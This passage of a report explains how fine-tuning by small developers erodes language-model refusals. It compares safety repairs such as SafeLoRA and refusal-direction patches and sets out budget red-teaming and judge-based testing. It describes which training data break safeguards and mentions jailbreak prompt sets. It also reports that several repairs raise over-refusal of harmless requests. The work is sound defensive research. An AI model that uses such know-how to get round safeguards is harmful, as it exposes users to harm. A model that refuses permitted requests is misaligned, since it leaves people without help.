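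The furniture company is in a similar position. If its assistant harms a customer, the original developer, the company and the shop could each blame one of the others. Each also has some reason to assume that another has already checked for the problem. A disclaimer doesn't solve this, and one developer in Gao and colleagues' study described disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility.

Guidance is often too vague to act on. The image creators wanted to know exactly which pictures they could train on, and how to fit the platforms' rules into their work. Employees of large organisations have the same trouble. One had instructions not to use an "untrusted third-party library" but no clear definition of the term, so his team sometimes had to decide for itself what counted. In the survey, 79 per cent agreed that interpreting risk policies was a challenge.

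Many also see no way to confirm that a model is safe. One developer told Gao and colleagues that "there is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough", and 85 per cent of survey respondents agreed that the lack of tests and benchmarks was a problem. Several creators of image models couldn't say with confidence that their models would never produce anything harmful. One of them said that without clear guidance, people are likely to treat safety work as slow and optional.

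I think this obstacle is smaller than it looks. Nobody can prove that a language model is safe, including the companies with hundreds of safety staff. A small developer can more easily check whether its own fine-tuning made the model less safe. The furniture company could compare its model before and after training, as Cao and colleagues did, without deciding how safe it needs to be.

The survey's two highest-scoring challenges, at 4.26 out of 5, were a shortage of staff and poor documentation of models and datasets. Developers are partly responsible for the second, because they often publish derivatives with model cards as empty as the ones they complain about.

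Some people don't want safer models. One image creator told Kang and colleagues that "ethics are boring" and that creators get attention by making the sexually or politically offensive pictures audiences want. Better instructions and free tools wouldn't change his mind. Twelve of the 19 interviewees did want platforms to ban models capable of serious harm, although people may give a more responsible answer to an interviewer than to their friends.

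### What five technical reports contain

A technical report can hold far more detail than a model card. The table compares four releases by startups with one by Ai2, a non-profit research institute. All five organisations are much better equipped than the furniture company, so their reports are closer to the best that small developers publish than to the average.

| Release | Base model | Safety tests published | Safeguards described |
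|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 (Nous Research) | Llama 3.1 405B and 70B; Qwen3 14B | One refusal benchmark, which mostly rewards answering; some unscored conversations | None in the main text |
| Trinity Large (Arcee) | None; trained from scratch | None mentioned in the abstract or introduction | No filtering of dangerous subjects mentioned in the section on pre-training data |
| INTELLECT-3 (Prime Intellect) | GLM-4.5-Air-Base | None mentioned in the abstract | None mentioned in the abstract |
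| Composer 2 (Cursor) | Kimi K2.5 | None mentioned in the conclusion | None mentioned in the conclusion |
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | None; trained from scratch | A set used during development, plus four new benchmarks | Safety scores checked during training |

Abstracts and conclusions are short, so a company that doesn't mention safety there has shown only what it chose to emphasise. The body of the report may still contain safety tests.

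Nous Research measured refusals, but mostly as a fault. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin et al., 2025) describes RefusalBench, a set of 166 prompts, written by hand, that cover 32 kinds of request leading models usually refuse. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 classified each answer as a refusal or not. A model earned credit for answering in 29 of the categories and for refusing in the other three, which cover harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm.

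The largest Hermes 4 model scored 57.1 when it wrote out its reasoning first and 43.2 when it didn't, while Llama 3.1 405B scored 21.7. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 74.3 with reasoning, compared with 42.2 for Qwen's own model of that size. Anyone building on Hermes 4 should therefore expect few refusals and plan to add a filter. But each score combines the two kinds of category, so readers can't tell from it how often the model refused where Nous Research wanted it to. The company published every answer from its evaluations, so an outsider could work this out.

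The company wants a model that answers, and its choice of test reflects that. Cost doesn't explain why the testing was so narrow. Training the largest version took 71,616 GPU-hours, which would cost over $200,000 at $3 an hour, while RefusalBench needed only 830 answers from each model over five runs.

Teknium and colleagues also tried out Hermes 4 in conversations with a simulated distressed user and in hostile role-play. They looked at whether the model stayed in character, and they considered it a strength that it gave fewer disclaimers than other models. They also found that changing the label on the model's turn from "assistant" to "me" markedly changed how it behaved. A developer who changes how conversations are formatted should therefore test the model again, even if the weights are the same.

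*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model that Arcee made with Prime Intellect and the data company DatologyAI. It was trained on 17 trillion tokens using 2,048 GPUs. Because Arcee trained the model from scratch, it could have kept dangerous material out of the data, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

The section on pre-training data explains how DatologyAI selected text for quality and generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic data, most of it by rewriting web pages. It doesn't mention leaving out dangerous subjects, though DatologyAI may have filtered some without describing it. The introduction presents the model as suitable for organisations that want to inspect and host a model themselves and know where its data came from. A list of what DatologyAI left out would be valuable to those customers.

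*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) identifies GLM-4.5-Air-Base in its abstract as the model's starting point. Because that is a base model, any refusals in INTELLECT-3 must come largely from Prime Intellect's own work. The rest of the abstract covers the training software and the model's results in maths, code, science and reasoning.

Cursor, which sells a programming tool, built Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, on much more material about code. The conclusion of *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) covers performance on programming tasks and plans for longer ones. Cursor serves the finished model without publishing its weights, so it has less need to make the model's refusals resistant to tampering, but it still needs to know whether the extra training weakened them.

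Ai2 published the most detailed safety results of the five. An appendix to *Olmo 3* (2025) covers the safety tests that its researchers ran during training and four that they held back, which cover toxic language, compliance with harmful requests, knowledge useful for making weapons, and social bias. Held-back tests are a better check because developers can gradually fit a model to tests they keep looking at, even without meaning to.

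The appendix also gives results for each test and compares Olmo with other models. The separate results matter because an average can hide a serious weakness. On a test whose prompts urge a model to act as a character without rules, the models' scores ranged from 1.8 to 83.0 (higher scores are safer).

Ai2 did not do this for the earlier OLMo 2. *EvalCards* (2025) criticised that model's documentation for reporting safety as a single average over six datasets, which made it impossible to judge any particular risk. The paper also found no risk assessment and no process for reporting flaws.

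Thinking Machines went further when it tested Inkling, which shows that a startup with enough money can publish serious safety work. The furniture company can't match Ai2 or Thinking Machines, but at almost no cost it could copy the most useful habit in Ai2's appendix by listing in its model card the name of each test and the scores before and after fine-tuning.

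## Keeping or restoring safeguards on a small budget

Before-and-after scores are most useful to the furniture company if it can act on a bad result. Researchers have proposed many methods to preserve a model's refusals through fine-tuning or restore them afterwards. Most cost a small team very little, but their results vary a lot. The simplest method can make a model several times more harmful if the team downloads the wrong dataset.

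### Choosing the model and screening the data

The starting model can matter more than anything the company does later. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three instruct models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on seven narrow tasks, including maths, medical questions and translation. Afterwards, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 20 per cent of harmful requests on average, Qwen2.5 to 19 per cent and Mistral to 79 per cent. Before any fine-tuning, Mistral's rate on one of the three test sets was already 65.5 per cent, against 12.75 for Llama and 9.5 for Qwen. The best repair in the paper brought Mistral down to 30 per cent, still worse than Llama without any repair.

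A larger model isn't necessarily a safer starting point. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) tested four instruct models on 1,840 harmful requests. Qwen3 4B gave harmful answers to 27 per cent of them, while Llama 3.2 1B, a quarter of its size, did so for 9 per cent. A short test of two or three candidates would reveal a gap that wide.

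Hsiung and colleagues found that a model loses slightly more safety when the new data resemble its original safety data. They suggest that a company selling fine-tuning as a service could compare a customer's data with the safety data behind each of its models, and train the model whose safety data are least similar. A small developer can rarely do this, because original developers seldom publish their safety data. It is more practical to check that both the base and instruct versions of a model are available, since SafeLoRA, a free method for repairing adapters, needs both.

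Screening the training data is difficult because the damaging examples look harmless. Hsiung and colleagues sorted the Alpaca dataset into 20 clusters, using the numbers that Llama 2 computes for each example, and each cluster held a different format of question. The 100 list questions that did so much damage in their experiments came from one of these clusters. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports a similar effect for outliers, the examples least typical of a harmless dataset. With outliers from Dolly, the harm peaked at 50 to 100 examples and then fell as the researchers added more.

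The furniture company could cluster its 5,000 conversations in the same way, read a few from each group, and rewrite some of the numbered assembly steps as ordinary sentences, which might take an afternoon. But both experiments trained models only on the suspicious examples, so they don't show how much safety a developer would gain by removing those examples from a larger dataset.

### Gentler training settings

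The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Zhang and colleagues compared rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴, and the higher rate reduced safety much more in all three models on most tasks. At that rate, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 31 per cent of requests after training on school maths, which did little harm in most of Cao and colleagues' runs. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* also found that harm rose at rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁵ and then levelled off.

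Lowering the learning rate is free, but the model may learn its task less well. In most of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the higher rate gave better task scores, so a developer who chooses settings by task score alone will tend to choose the rate that does more damage to safeguards. It makes sense to start low and raise the rate only if the model isn't learning enough.

The first few training steps deserve particular care. In one set of experiments, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) raised the learning rate gradually over 10 steps, because early steps at the full rate could break the model's refusals before the paper's protective method took effect. Most training software offers this "warm-up" as a single setting.

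It is less clear whether shorter training helps. *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that protective methods fail after too many passes through the data. But when Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on harmless tasks for five passes, safety generally fell during the first two and then recovered. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start, and the researchers don't know why. Stopping early could therefore leave a model at its least safe point. Saving a copy after each pass and testing all of them is safer than following a fixed rule about when to stop.

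### Adding refusals to the training data

Ordinary support conversations contain no refusals of harmful requests, so the obvious remedy is to add some. If these safety examples make up a share *r* of the training data, the software in effect tries to minimise

*L*(task) + *r* / (1 − *r*) × *L*(safety)

where each *L* is the average penalty on that kind of example. At *r* = 0.1, safety counts for a ninth as much as the task. The furniture company would have to add about 550 refusals to its 5,000 conversations, and training would take roughly a ninth longer.

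The source of the refusals matters a lot. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, fine-tuned four models on five narrow tasks, with safety examples making up 10 per cent of the data. They took the examples from two public datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails, or had each model write its own. The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers after training.

| Model | No safety data | Aegis | BeaverTails | Written by the model |
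|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.0 | 2.5 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.3 | 3.6 | 31.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.4 | 11.8 | 42.2 | 10.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.5 | 12.8 | 43.4 | 13.7 |

BeaverTails made three of the four models much worse, and the problem appeared in more than one study. When Zhang and colleagues added one safety example for every hundred task examples, random examples from BeaverTails raised Llama 3's rate from 20 to 59 per cent, while random examples from Aegis lowered it to 7.5. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) tried to strengthen three instruct models before the main experiment, using 5,000 BeaverTails answers labelled as safe. The rate rose from 55 to 79 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 43 to 55 for Qwen3.5 9B, and only Qwen3.5 4B improved.

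The dataset's answers are probably at fault. When Hsiung and colleagues used the same requests with answers from Llama 2's chat version, the rate of harmful answers from the model they were training fell from 63 to 3 per cent. A harmless answer can still engage with the request, which would teach a model to start helping. Long answers seem to be a warning sign. When Zhang and colleagues picked the longest answers from Aegis, the better dataset, Llama 3's rate rose to 54 per cent. A small developer should read a sample of any safety dataset before using it and prefer short, plain refusals.

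It also helps to train on harmful requests that the model currently answers. Zhang and colleagues divided harmful requests into those a model already refused and those it answered, then paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal. Training on the answered requests worked better for all three models. Their full method ranks examples by how much refusal each would add to the model's current answer, and it cut Llama 3's rate to 4 per cent with Aegis and 14 per cent with BeaverTails.

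Fang and colleagues use a similar idea to work around the lack of published safety data. The model writes harmful requests and answers them, and a guard model identifies the unsafe answers so that they can be revised. Where possible, examples with revised answers make up half of the safety data. OLMo 2's original safety data are public, so the researchers could compare the two sets directly, and the generated examples worked about as well.

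Task accuracy usually fell by less than 1 point in Fang and colleagues' tests and by no more than about 2 in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but Mistral lost 9 points on a test of what pronouns refer to and 4 on medical questions. Over-refusal is a more common problem. Zhang and colleagues found that it generally rose as harmful answers fell, and *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that too many safety examples can make a model reject harmless requests. It is therefore better to start with a few hundred good examples than with several thousand mediocre ones.

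General refusals also don't teach a model every kind of restraint. Examples of refusing weapons requests, for instance, wouldn't teach the furniture company's assistant to protect a customer's address. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that learned behaviour acceptable in research tasks, then misbehaved on questions where privacy mattered. Adding generic safety data didn't reliably fix this, even at four times the quantity of training data. The furniture company might have a similar problem if its old conversations show agents reading out order details after checks that don't appear in the text.

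### SafeLoRA and Lisa

Other methods limit how far, or in which direction, fine-tuning can move the weights. SafeLoRA is technically a repair, because it changes an adapter once training has finished. For each layer it first computes

*V* = *W*(instruct) − *W*(base)

which is the change that the original developer's second round of training made. SafeLoRA treats *V* as a guide to the directions that matter for safety, although the same training also taught the model to follow instructions. It then works out which part of the adapter's correction lies in those directions. If that part differs too much from the whole correction, it keeps only that part. This takes no data and no further training.

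Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA on harmless tasks, using one rented GPU. The table shows the version of each 8-billion-parameter model with the best task accuracy. Before fine-tuning, the Llama model gave harmful answers to 5.1 per cent of requests and the Qwen model to 6.8 per cent.

| Model and task | LoRA: accuracy | LoRA: harmful | SafeLoRA: accuracy | SafeLoRA: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
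| Llama 3.1, school maths | 68.5% | 6.9% | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1, science | 74.1% | 3.6% | 69.9% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3, school maths | 76.8% | 7.0% | 81.6% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3, science | 77.7% | 5.7% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

SafeLoRA helped both models with maths, but made both worse at science and more harmful. Choosing the safest version instead of the most accurate can also lower accuracy a lot for little gain in safety. For Llama and maths, it would reduce harmful answers by another 0.7 points but lower accuracy by 18 points.

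Some of SafeLoRA's most impressive results are misleading. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3 4B seemed to give harmful answers to 49 per cent of requests, and SafeLoRA cut this to 6 per cent. But models trained on this task often replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and the guard model used as a judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. SafeLoRA had partly restored the model's ability to write sentences, which is useful but different from restoring its safeguards.

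Entesari and Fazlyab gave SafeLoRA a much harder test, in which half the training examples were harmful. With ordinary training on maths, Qwen3.5 4B reached 63 per cent accuracy and gave harmful answers to 64 per cent of requests. SafeLoRA held harmful answers to 36 per cent, about where the model had started, but it did so largely by undoing what the model had learned, and accuracy was only 13.5 per cent. On a simpler task, judging whether film reviews were positive, accuracy fell only from 97 to 95 per cent.

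During training, Lisa alternates between the task and a set of safety examples, and adds a penalty that pulls the weights back towards those of the original, safer model. It therefore needs good safety data, as mixing does, and spends part of the training time on these examples. In the same maths test, Lisa reduced harmful answers only to 53 per cent, and accuracy fell to 29 per cent. For Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced harmful answers from 89 to 85 per cent, though accuracy rose from 36 to 43 per cent.

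Lisa did better when fewer of the examples were harmful. When 5 per cent of the examples mixed into the film reviews were harmful, the model gave harmful answers 42.5 per cent of the time after ordinary training, 39.5 per cent with Lisa and 35.1 per cent with SafeLoRA, compared with 35.0 per cent before training. The furniture company's archive would be closer to this case if it contained a few nasty exchanges. Entesari and Fazlyab didn't test wholly harmless data, so their results are only indirect evidence about most accidental loss of safeguards.

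Approaches that track only the average penalty on safety examples can miss large failures on a few requests, because many easy ones hide them. The paper's own method limits the share of safety examples on which the model may get noticeably worse, here to 5 per cent, and adjusts a training step only when the step risks exceeding that limit. In the maths test, harmful answers stayed at 36 per cent and accuracy reached 27 per cent, twice SafeLoRA's figure but less than half that of ordinary training. Each step takes about twice as long, which might add a few dollars to the cost of a small fine-tuning job.

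### Patches for finished models

Mixing refusals into the training data doesn't help someone who has downloaded a finished derivative and doesn't have that data. SafetyLock, RESTA and the Safety Direction Adapter are meant for this situation. With each, someone works out a correction once from an instruct model, and other developers can then apply it to many of that model's derivatives without retraining them.

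SafetyLock leaves the weights alone and adds fixed amounts to the model's internal calculations every time it runs. RESTA changes the weights. Its makers take an instruct model, compare it with a deliberately unsafe version, and call the difference *δ*. A developer then adds a fraction *γ* of that difference to the derivative:

*θ*(patched) = *θ*(derivative) + *γδ*

Since *θ* is the full set of weights, *δ* contains as many numbers as the model itself.

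The Safety Direction Adapter, from Han and Takahashi, is much smaller. For a weight matrix *W*, the update is

Δ*W* = *λv*(*v*ᵀ*W*)

In this formula, *v* is a direction in the space of numbers that a model computes as it reads. Han and Takahashi find it by giving the instruct model harmful and harmless requests, recording its internal numbers just before the answer begins, and subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one. So *v* represents how harmful requests differ from harmless ones inside a model whose refusals still work. They scale *v* to length 1 and, in their main version, calculate a separate *v* for each layer.

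The update multiplies the part of the matrix's output that lies along *v* by 1 + *λ* and leaves the rest unchanged. For the smallest models, *λ* is set to 0.2, which makes that part 20 per cent stronger. The update is the product of one column and one row, so it fits in an ordinary LoRA file, and a developer can detach the patch if it causes trouble. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix needs only 8,192 extra numbers. Han and Takahashi warn that people could misuse such directions to weaken refusals, and they plan a controlled release.

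Finding the directions for a model with 1 to 2 billion parameters takes one to two minutes on a single V100, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2017. In that time, the model processes about 6,000 requests without writing any answers. The same patch can then be used on every model in the family.

Han and Takahashi tested the patches on the derivatives from their audit. The table shows the average change in each score. A negative number for over-refusal means the patched models refused more harmless requests.

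| Patch and models | Safety | Cyber | Over-refusal | General ability | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock, eight Llama 1B models | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 | −2.4 |
| RESTA, same models | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| Safety Direction Adapter, same models | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Safety Direction Adapter, four Qwen 1.7B | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Safety Direction Adapter, four Llama 8B | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
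| Safety Direction Adapter, four Qwen 27B | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

The gain of 8.5 points took the small Llama models from 50.9 to 59.3 on safety, above the instruct model's 55.8. Their unchanged score for general ability offers little reassurance, because the instruct model scored only 16.9 out of 100 and the derivatives averaged 7.3, which left little to lose. In the 27-billion-parameter models, the patch visibly worsened both over-refusal and ability. SafetyLock did badly here, but Han and Takahashi used one fixed strength throughout. SafetyLock's makers reported that it cut harmful answers from about 60 per cent to under 1 per cent on models they had made harmful themselves.

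The averages also include three small Llama models that the adapter made worse on the mean of the four axes: code-instruct by 2.0 points, Vikhr by 1.8 and CyberXP by 1.1. Vikhr was already safer than the instruct model, so it had little to gain. Aegis, a derivative that shares its name with the safety dataset, probably never had Meta's refusals. It gained 6.5 points.

Part of the over-refusal comes from the choice of harmless requests. The main version uses many that look suspicious, so subtracting their average can push the model away from answering them. When Han and Takahashi used everyday Alpaca requests instead, Vikhr's change in over-refusal score went from −4.8 points to +1.2, and its overall result from −1.8 to +0.5. A second model improved in the same way, though its safety gain shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6. They tried this on only those two models, but ordinary requests are a good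 starting point for anyone making such a patch.

All these figures depend on the audit's unreliable judges. Scoring the same answers with only one of the three judges could turn a safety gain into a loss. Some labels changed even though the model's answer began almost identically with and without the patch. RESTA and the Safety Direction Adapter look roughly equal on this evidence, and a developer who doesn't want to annoy customers might reasonably prefer RESTA.

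*HyperSafe* (2026) reports much better results with a small extra network that runs alongside a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning had raised the average rate of harmful answers from 1–5 per cent to 19–31 per cent. The extra network reduced it to below 1 per cent on all 12 held-out datasets and changed task accuracy by no more than 1 point. The network is 3 to 4 per cent of the main model's size, or about 300 million parameters for an 8-billion-parameter model. Somebody has to train it, so a small team would probably depend on a ready-made version.

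### Users who adapt and people who hold the weights

Nearly all these results come from fixed lists of questions. A real user who gets a refusal can rephrase the request, invent a story around it, or run software that searches for wording that works. Han and Takahashi didn't test their adapter against such software. They also built the adapter using about 60 per cent of each benchmark's questions and tested it on the rest, so the test questions closely resemble the ones used to build it.

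This objection is weaker than it sounds when safeguards are lost by accident. The furniture company wants to restore the refusals its model had before training, and a persistent user could sometimes get past those too. Fang and colleagues also tested WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts written to get round refusals. Maths training raised Llama 3's rate of harmful answers to these prompts from 10.5 to 22.9 per cent, but mixing the model's own safety examples into the training data brought the rate below 1 per cent. The prompts were fixed in advance, so this doesn't show how the model would do against someone who learns from each refusal, but it does show that the added examples taught it to reject more than blunt requests.

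The objection about weights is decisive for published models, because none of these methods was built to stop a downloader from detaching a patch or fine-tuning the refusals away. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that SaLoRA, a relative of SafeLoRA that works during training, preserved refusals when the training data were harmless but mostly failed when some were openly harmful. A small Llama model refused 82 per cent of harmful requests before training on harmless data, 95 per cent after ordinary LoRA and 99 per cent after SaLoRA. When 5 per cent of the data were openly harmful, attacks succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time after ordinary training, and with SaLoRA they succeeded 84 per cent of the time on Llama and 88 per cent on Qwen.

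A small team that wants to avoid losing safeguards by accident should start with a well-behaved instruct model, a low learning rate and a few hundred short refusals that somebody has read. This combination has the best evidence for the money, and the furniture company could probably set it up in a couple of days. SafeLoRA is worth trying afterwards because it is free, provided the company compares the adapter before and after and is willing to discard the repaired one. Lisa is a weaker option because it needs the same safety examples as mixing and has worse results, at least on the harmful data Entesari and Fazlyab used to test it.

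RESTA and the Safety Direction Adapter suit a developer who has to use someone else's derivative model and can't retrain it. Either patch may help, but the adapter made some models worse overall, so the developer needs to test each patched model on both harmless and harmful requests before anyone uses it.

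## Testing and red-teaming on a small budget

By this point the furniture company may have several versions of its assistant: the instruct model it downloaded, the fine-tuned one, and perhaps a copy repaired with SafeLoRA. One engineer can find out in about a week whether the later versions are less safe than the first, using free software and perhaps $50 of computing. The engineer asks every version the same questions, runs a program that tries known jailbreaks on them, and has people use the assistant in the ways most likely to go wrong. Few developers document even the first of these steps. These tests won't show how much harm an expert attacker could do with the weights. OpenAI needed specialists and outside partners to estimate that for one of its own models.

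### The same questions before and after

The comparison needs three sets of prompts, because a model can get worse in more than one direction.

| Prompts | Number | Source | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 320 | A public benchmark such as HarmBench | More answers than before |
| Harmless requests that look suspicious | 200 | A public over-refusal benchmark | More refusals than before |
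| Requests from the company's own work | 300 | Old conversations kept out of the training data, plus some the team writes | Wrong, dangerous or indiscreet answers |

The first two sizes match sets that Han and Takahashi used in their audit. Nobody else will write the third set, which should include questions that have a dangerous answer even if the customer means no harm. Someone with a stained sofa may ask which cleaning products to mix, and some mixtures give off toxic gas. Someone assembling a wardrobe may ask whether they can skip the bracket that holds it to the wall. Someone claiming to be a customer's husband may ask where the delivery is going.

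Both models have to run with the same system prompt, quantization, chat template and settings, or the engineer will measure the effects of those differences instead. If the company plans to publish the weights, it should also test the model without a system prompt or filter. If it added refusals to the training data, it should test with requests that weren't in that data.

With three answers per prompt, two models produce about 4,900 answers. Generating them on a rented GPU probably takes an hour or two, and grading them with another language model costs perhaps $10. Before looking at any scores, the engineer should write down which result would stop the release, because it is very easy to dismiss a bad score afterwards.

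### What 320 prompts can show

Suppose the original model fulfils 32 of the 320 harmful requests (10 per cent) and the fine-tuned one fulfils 48 (15 per cent). The standard test for two independent samples divides the difference by the variation that chance alone would produce:

*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the average of the two rates, 12.5 per cent, and *n* is 320. The result is 0.05 / 0.0261, or 1.91. The usual 95 per cent test requires 1.96, so the rise falls just short. The company shouldn't conclude that its model is as safe as before, because a test of this size will miss a true rise of 5 points about half the time.

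The independent-samples formula wastes information, though, because both models answered the same prompts. Some requests are so blatant that almost any model refuses them, and others are so mild that almost any model answers. The formula treats this variety as noise, although it affects both models alike. Pairing the answers prompt by prompt removes most of it. The results might look like this:

| | Fine-tuned model refuses | Fine-tuned model complies |
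|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 264 | 24 |
| Original complies | 8 | 24 |

The totals are still 32 and 48. But 288 prompts got the same verdict from both models and carry no information about which is safer. Only the other 32 do. If fine-tuning made no difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely, like heads and tails. McNemar's test, the standard one for paired yes-or-no results, compares the two counts:

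*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*) = (24 − 8) / √32 = 2.83

This passes easily. Pairing helps only to the extent that both models fail on the same prompts, as a model and its derivative usually do. If their answers were independent, about 43 prompts would change one way and 27 the other, and *z* would drop back to 1.91.

Large losses of safety take far fewer prompts to detect. In controlled experiments by Cao and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model went from fulfilling under 1 per cent of harmful requests to at least 34 per cent. Given 20 such prompts, the original would probably refuse them all and the derivative would answer about seven. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all seven would go the same way only one time in 64. A small team can therefore spend an afternoon testing and detect the kind of accidental damage that should worry it most. If a tenth of the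 verdicts changed, reliably detecting a rise of 3 percentage points would take nearly 900 prompts, even with pairing.

Even if a model passes every one of the company's own test prompts, it may still fail in use. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent prompts is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a rate of 1 per cent, that chance is 0.049, so a model that fails once in every hundred conversations still has about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. After a test with no failures, the highest plausible failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of prompts. An assistant that handles 10,000 conversations a month could therefore pass the 300-prompt test and still give 100 bad answers a month. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 prompts with no failures.

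That calculation is also valid only if the 300 prompts represent what customers ask, as a random sample of old conversations roughly does. Prompts from a public benchmark and awkward cases that the team invented don't, so the engineer should count those separately.

### Different runs, different scores

A developer who repeats a test exactly may get a different result. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the Dolly dataset five times, changing only the random seed, a number that controls the randomness in training. After four passes through the data, the models fulfilled between 73 and 82 per cent of 440 harmful requests. Some of that spread came from randomness in the models' answers. One fine-tuned model, asked twice to insult Asian students, told the user to be ashamed the first time and produced xenophobic abuse the second.

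A nine-point gap between two runs of the same recipe is bigger than many of the effects a developer would want to measure. It matters less to the furniture company than to a researcher, because the company can test the one file it releases. But last month's results don't carry over to a model retrained this month, even on the same conversations.

The randomness in a model's answers depends largely on temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks a less probable word. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four instruct models with 7 to 12 billion parameters 876 harmful prompts, 20 times each, at four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the prompts got different verdicts across tries. At temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable word, 5 to 12 per cent still did. Larsen attributes this to tiny rounding differences in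 GPU arithmetic and to inconsistency in the judge that gave the verdicts.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single answer matched the majority verdict for that prompt 98.7 per cent of the time at temperature zero and 90.3 per cent at temperature one. Larsen therefore recommends one answer per prompt at zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. Developers should test at the temperature their product will use and average the verdicts for each prompt. The extra answers reduce the noise within each prompt but don't add new prompts, so five answers to each of 320 prompts aren't 1,600 independent results.

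Averages can also hide what a persistent user would find. If a model fulfils a harmful request one time in five, a user who generates five answers will get at least one harmful answer about two-thirds of the time. A company that lets customers regenerate answers should therefore also count the prompts that produced at least one harmful answer.

### Which judge, and which instructions

Reading 4,900 answers by hand is tedious, so developers use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Han and Takahashi's three judges were unanimous on only about 22 per cent of answers. They mostly chose between two labels, and three judges choosing between two labels at random would all agree 25 per cent of the time. At least one judge was probably applying a very different standard from the others. Some of the answers were surely hard to classify, but that alone wouldn't push agreement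 below chance.

The choice of judge could then decide whether a method worked. The table shows the average change in safety score after Han and Takahashi applied their Safety Direction Adapter. (The rows for single judges leave out a few derivatives.)

| Judge | Small Llama derivatives | Small Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the three | +8.5 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +12.1 | −3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.1 | +2.0 |
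| Gemma-3-4B | −0.1 | −22.0 |

Searching the answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry" is not a reliable way to measure refusals. A rule of that kind made the patch appear to worsen over-refusal in the largest Qwen models by 27.3 points, compared with 7.6 points under majority vote.

The judge's instructions also affect the results. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of the instructions for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. With each version, the judge graded the same answers from six models to 400 HarmBench requests. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent depending on the version. Most of the variation came from surface wording. For example, versions that described the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist" were consistently stricter than ones that called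 it a "senior AI safety evaluator".

Much of the trouble is in the copyright requests, which make up a quarter of HarmBench. Their harmful rate moved by 39.6 points, while no other category's moved by more than 5.4. Larsen also found copyright requests by far the least stable, with 89 per cent of them changing verdicts often, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests. Unless a product is likely to reproduce books or song lyrics, the engineer can replace the copyright prompts with others. Zhang also found that the safest and least safe of the six models kept their ranks under nearly every wording, so a large difference between two models should still show up with an imperfect judge.

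Judges are weaker on the questions that a particular business cares about. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that they are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated areas such as finance and better at recognizing explicit harm such as violence. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* and found that their verdicts seldom changed when the definition of safety or the context differed from their prior assumptions. If the furniture company tells a judge that revealing a delivery date to a stranger counts as a failure, the judge may still rate it harmless. For judges of AI agents, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that rewording a safety policy without changing its meaning flipped up to 9.1 per cent of verdicts, beyond the judges' normal inconsistency.

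A small team can limit the damage by using the same judge and instructions for both models. Judges trained for a particular benchmark are a good choice. The one Fraser and colleagues used has 7 billion parameters, so it runs on a single GPU, and its makers trained it on 2,640 answers that people had labelled. Using the same judge doesn't cancel every error, because fine-tuning often changes a model's style, and earlier work that Zhang cites found that a style change can make a judge miss many more harmful answers.

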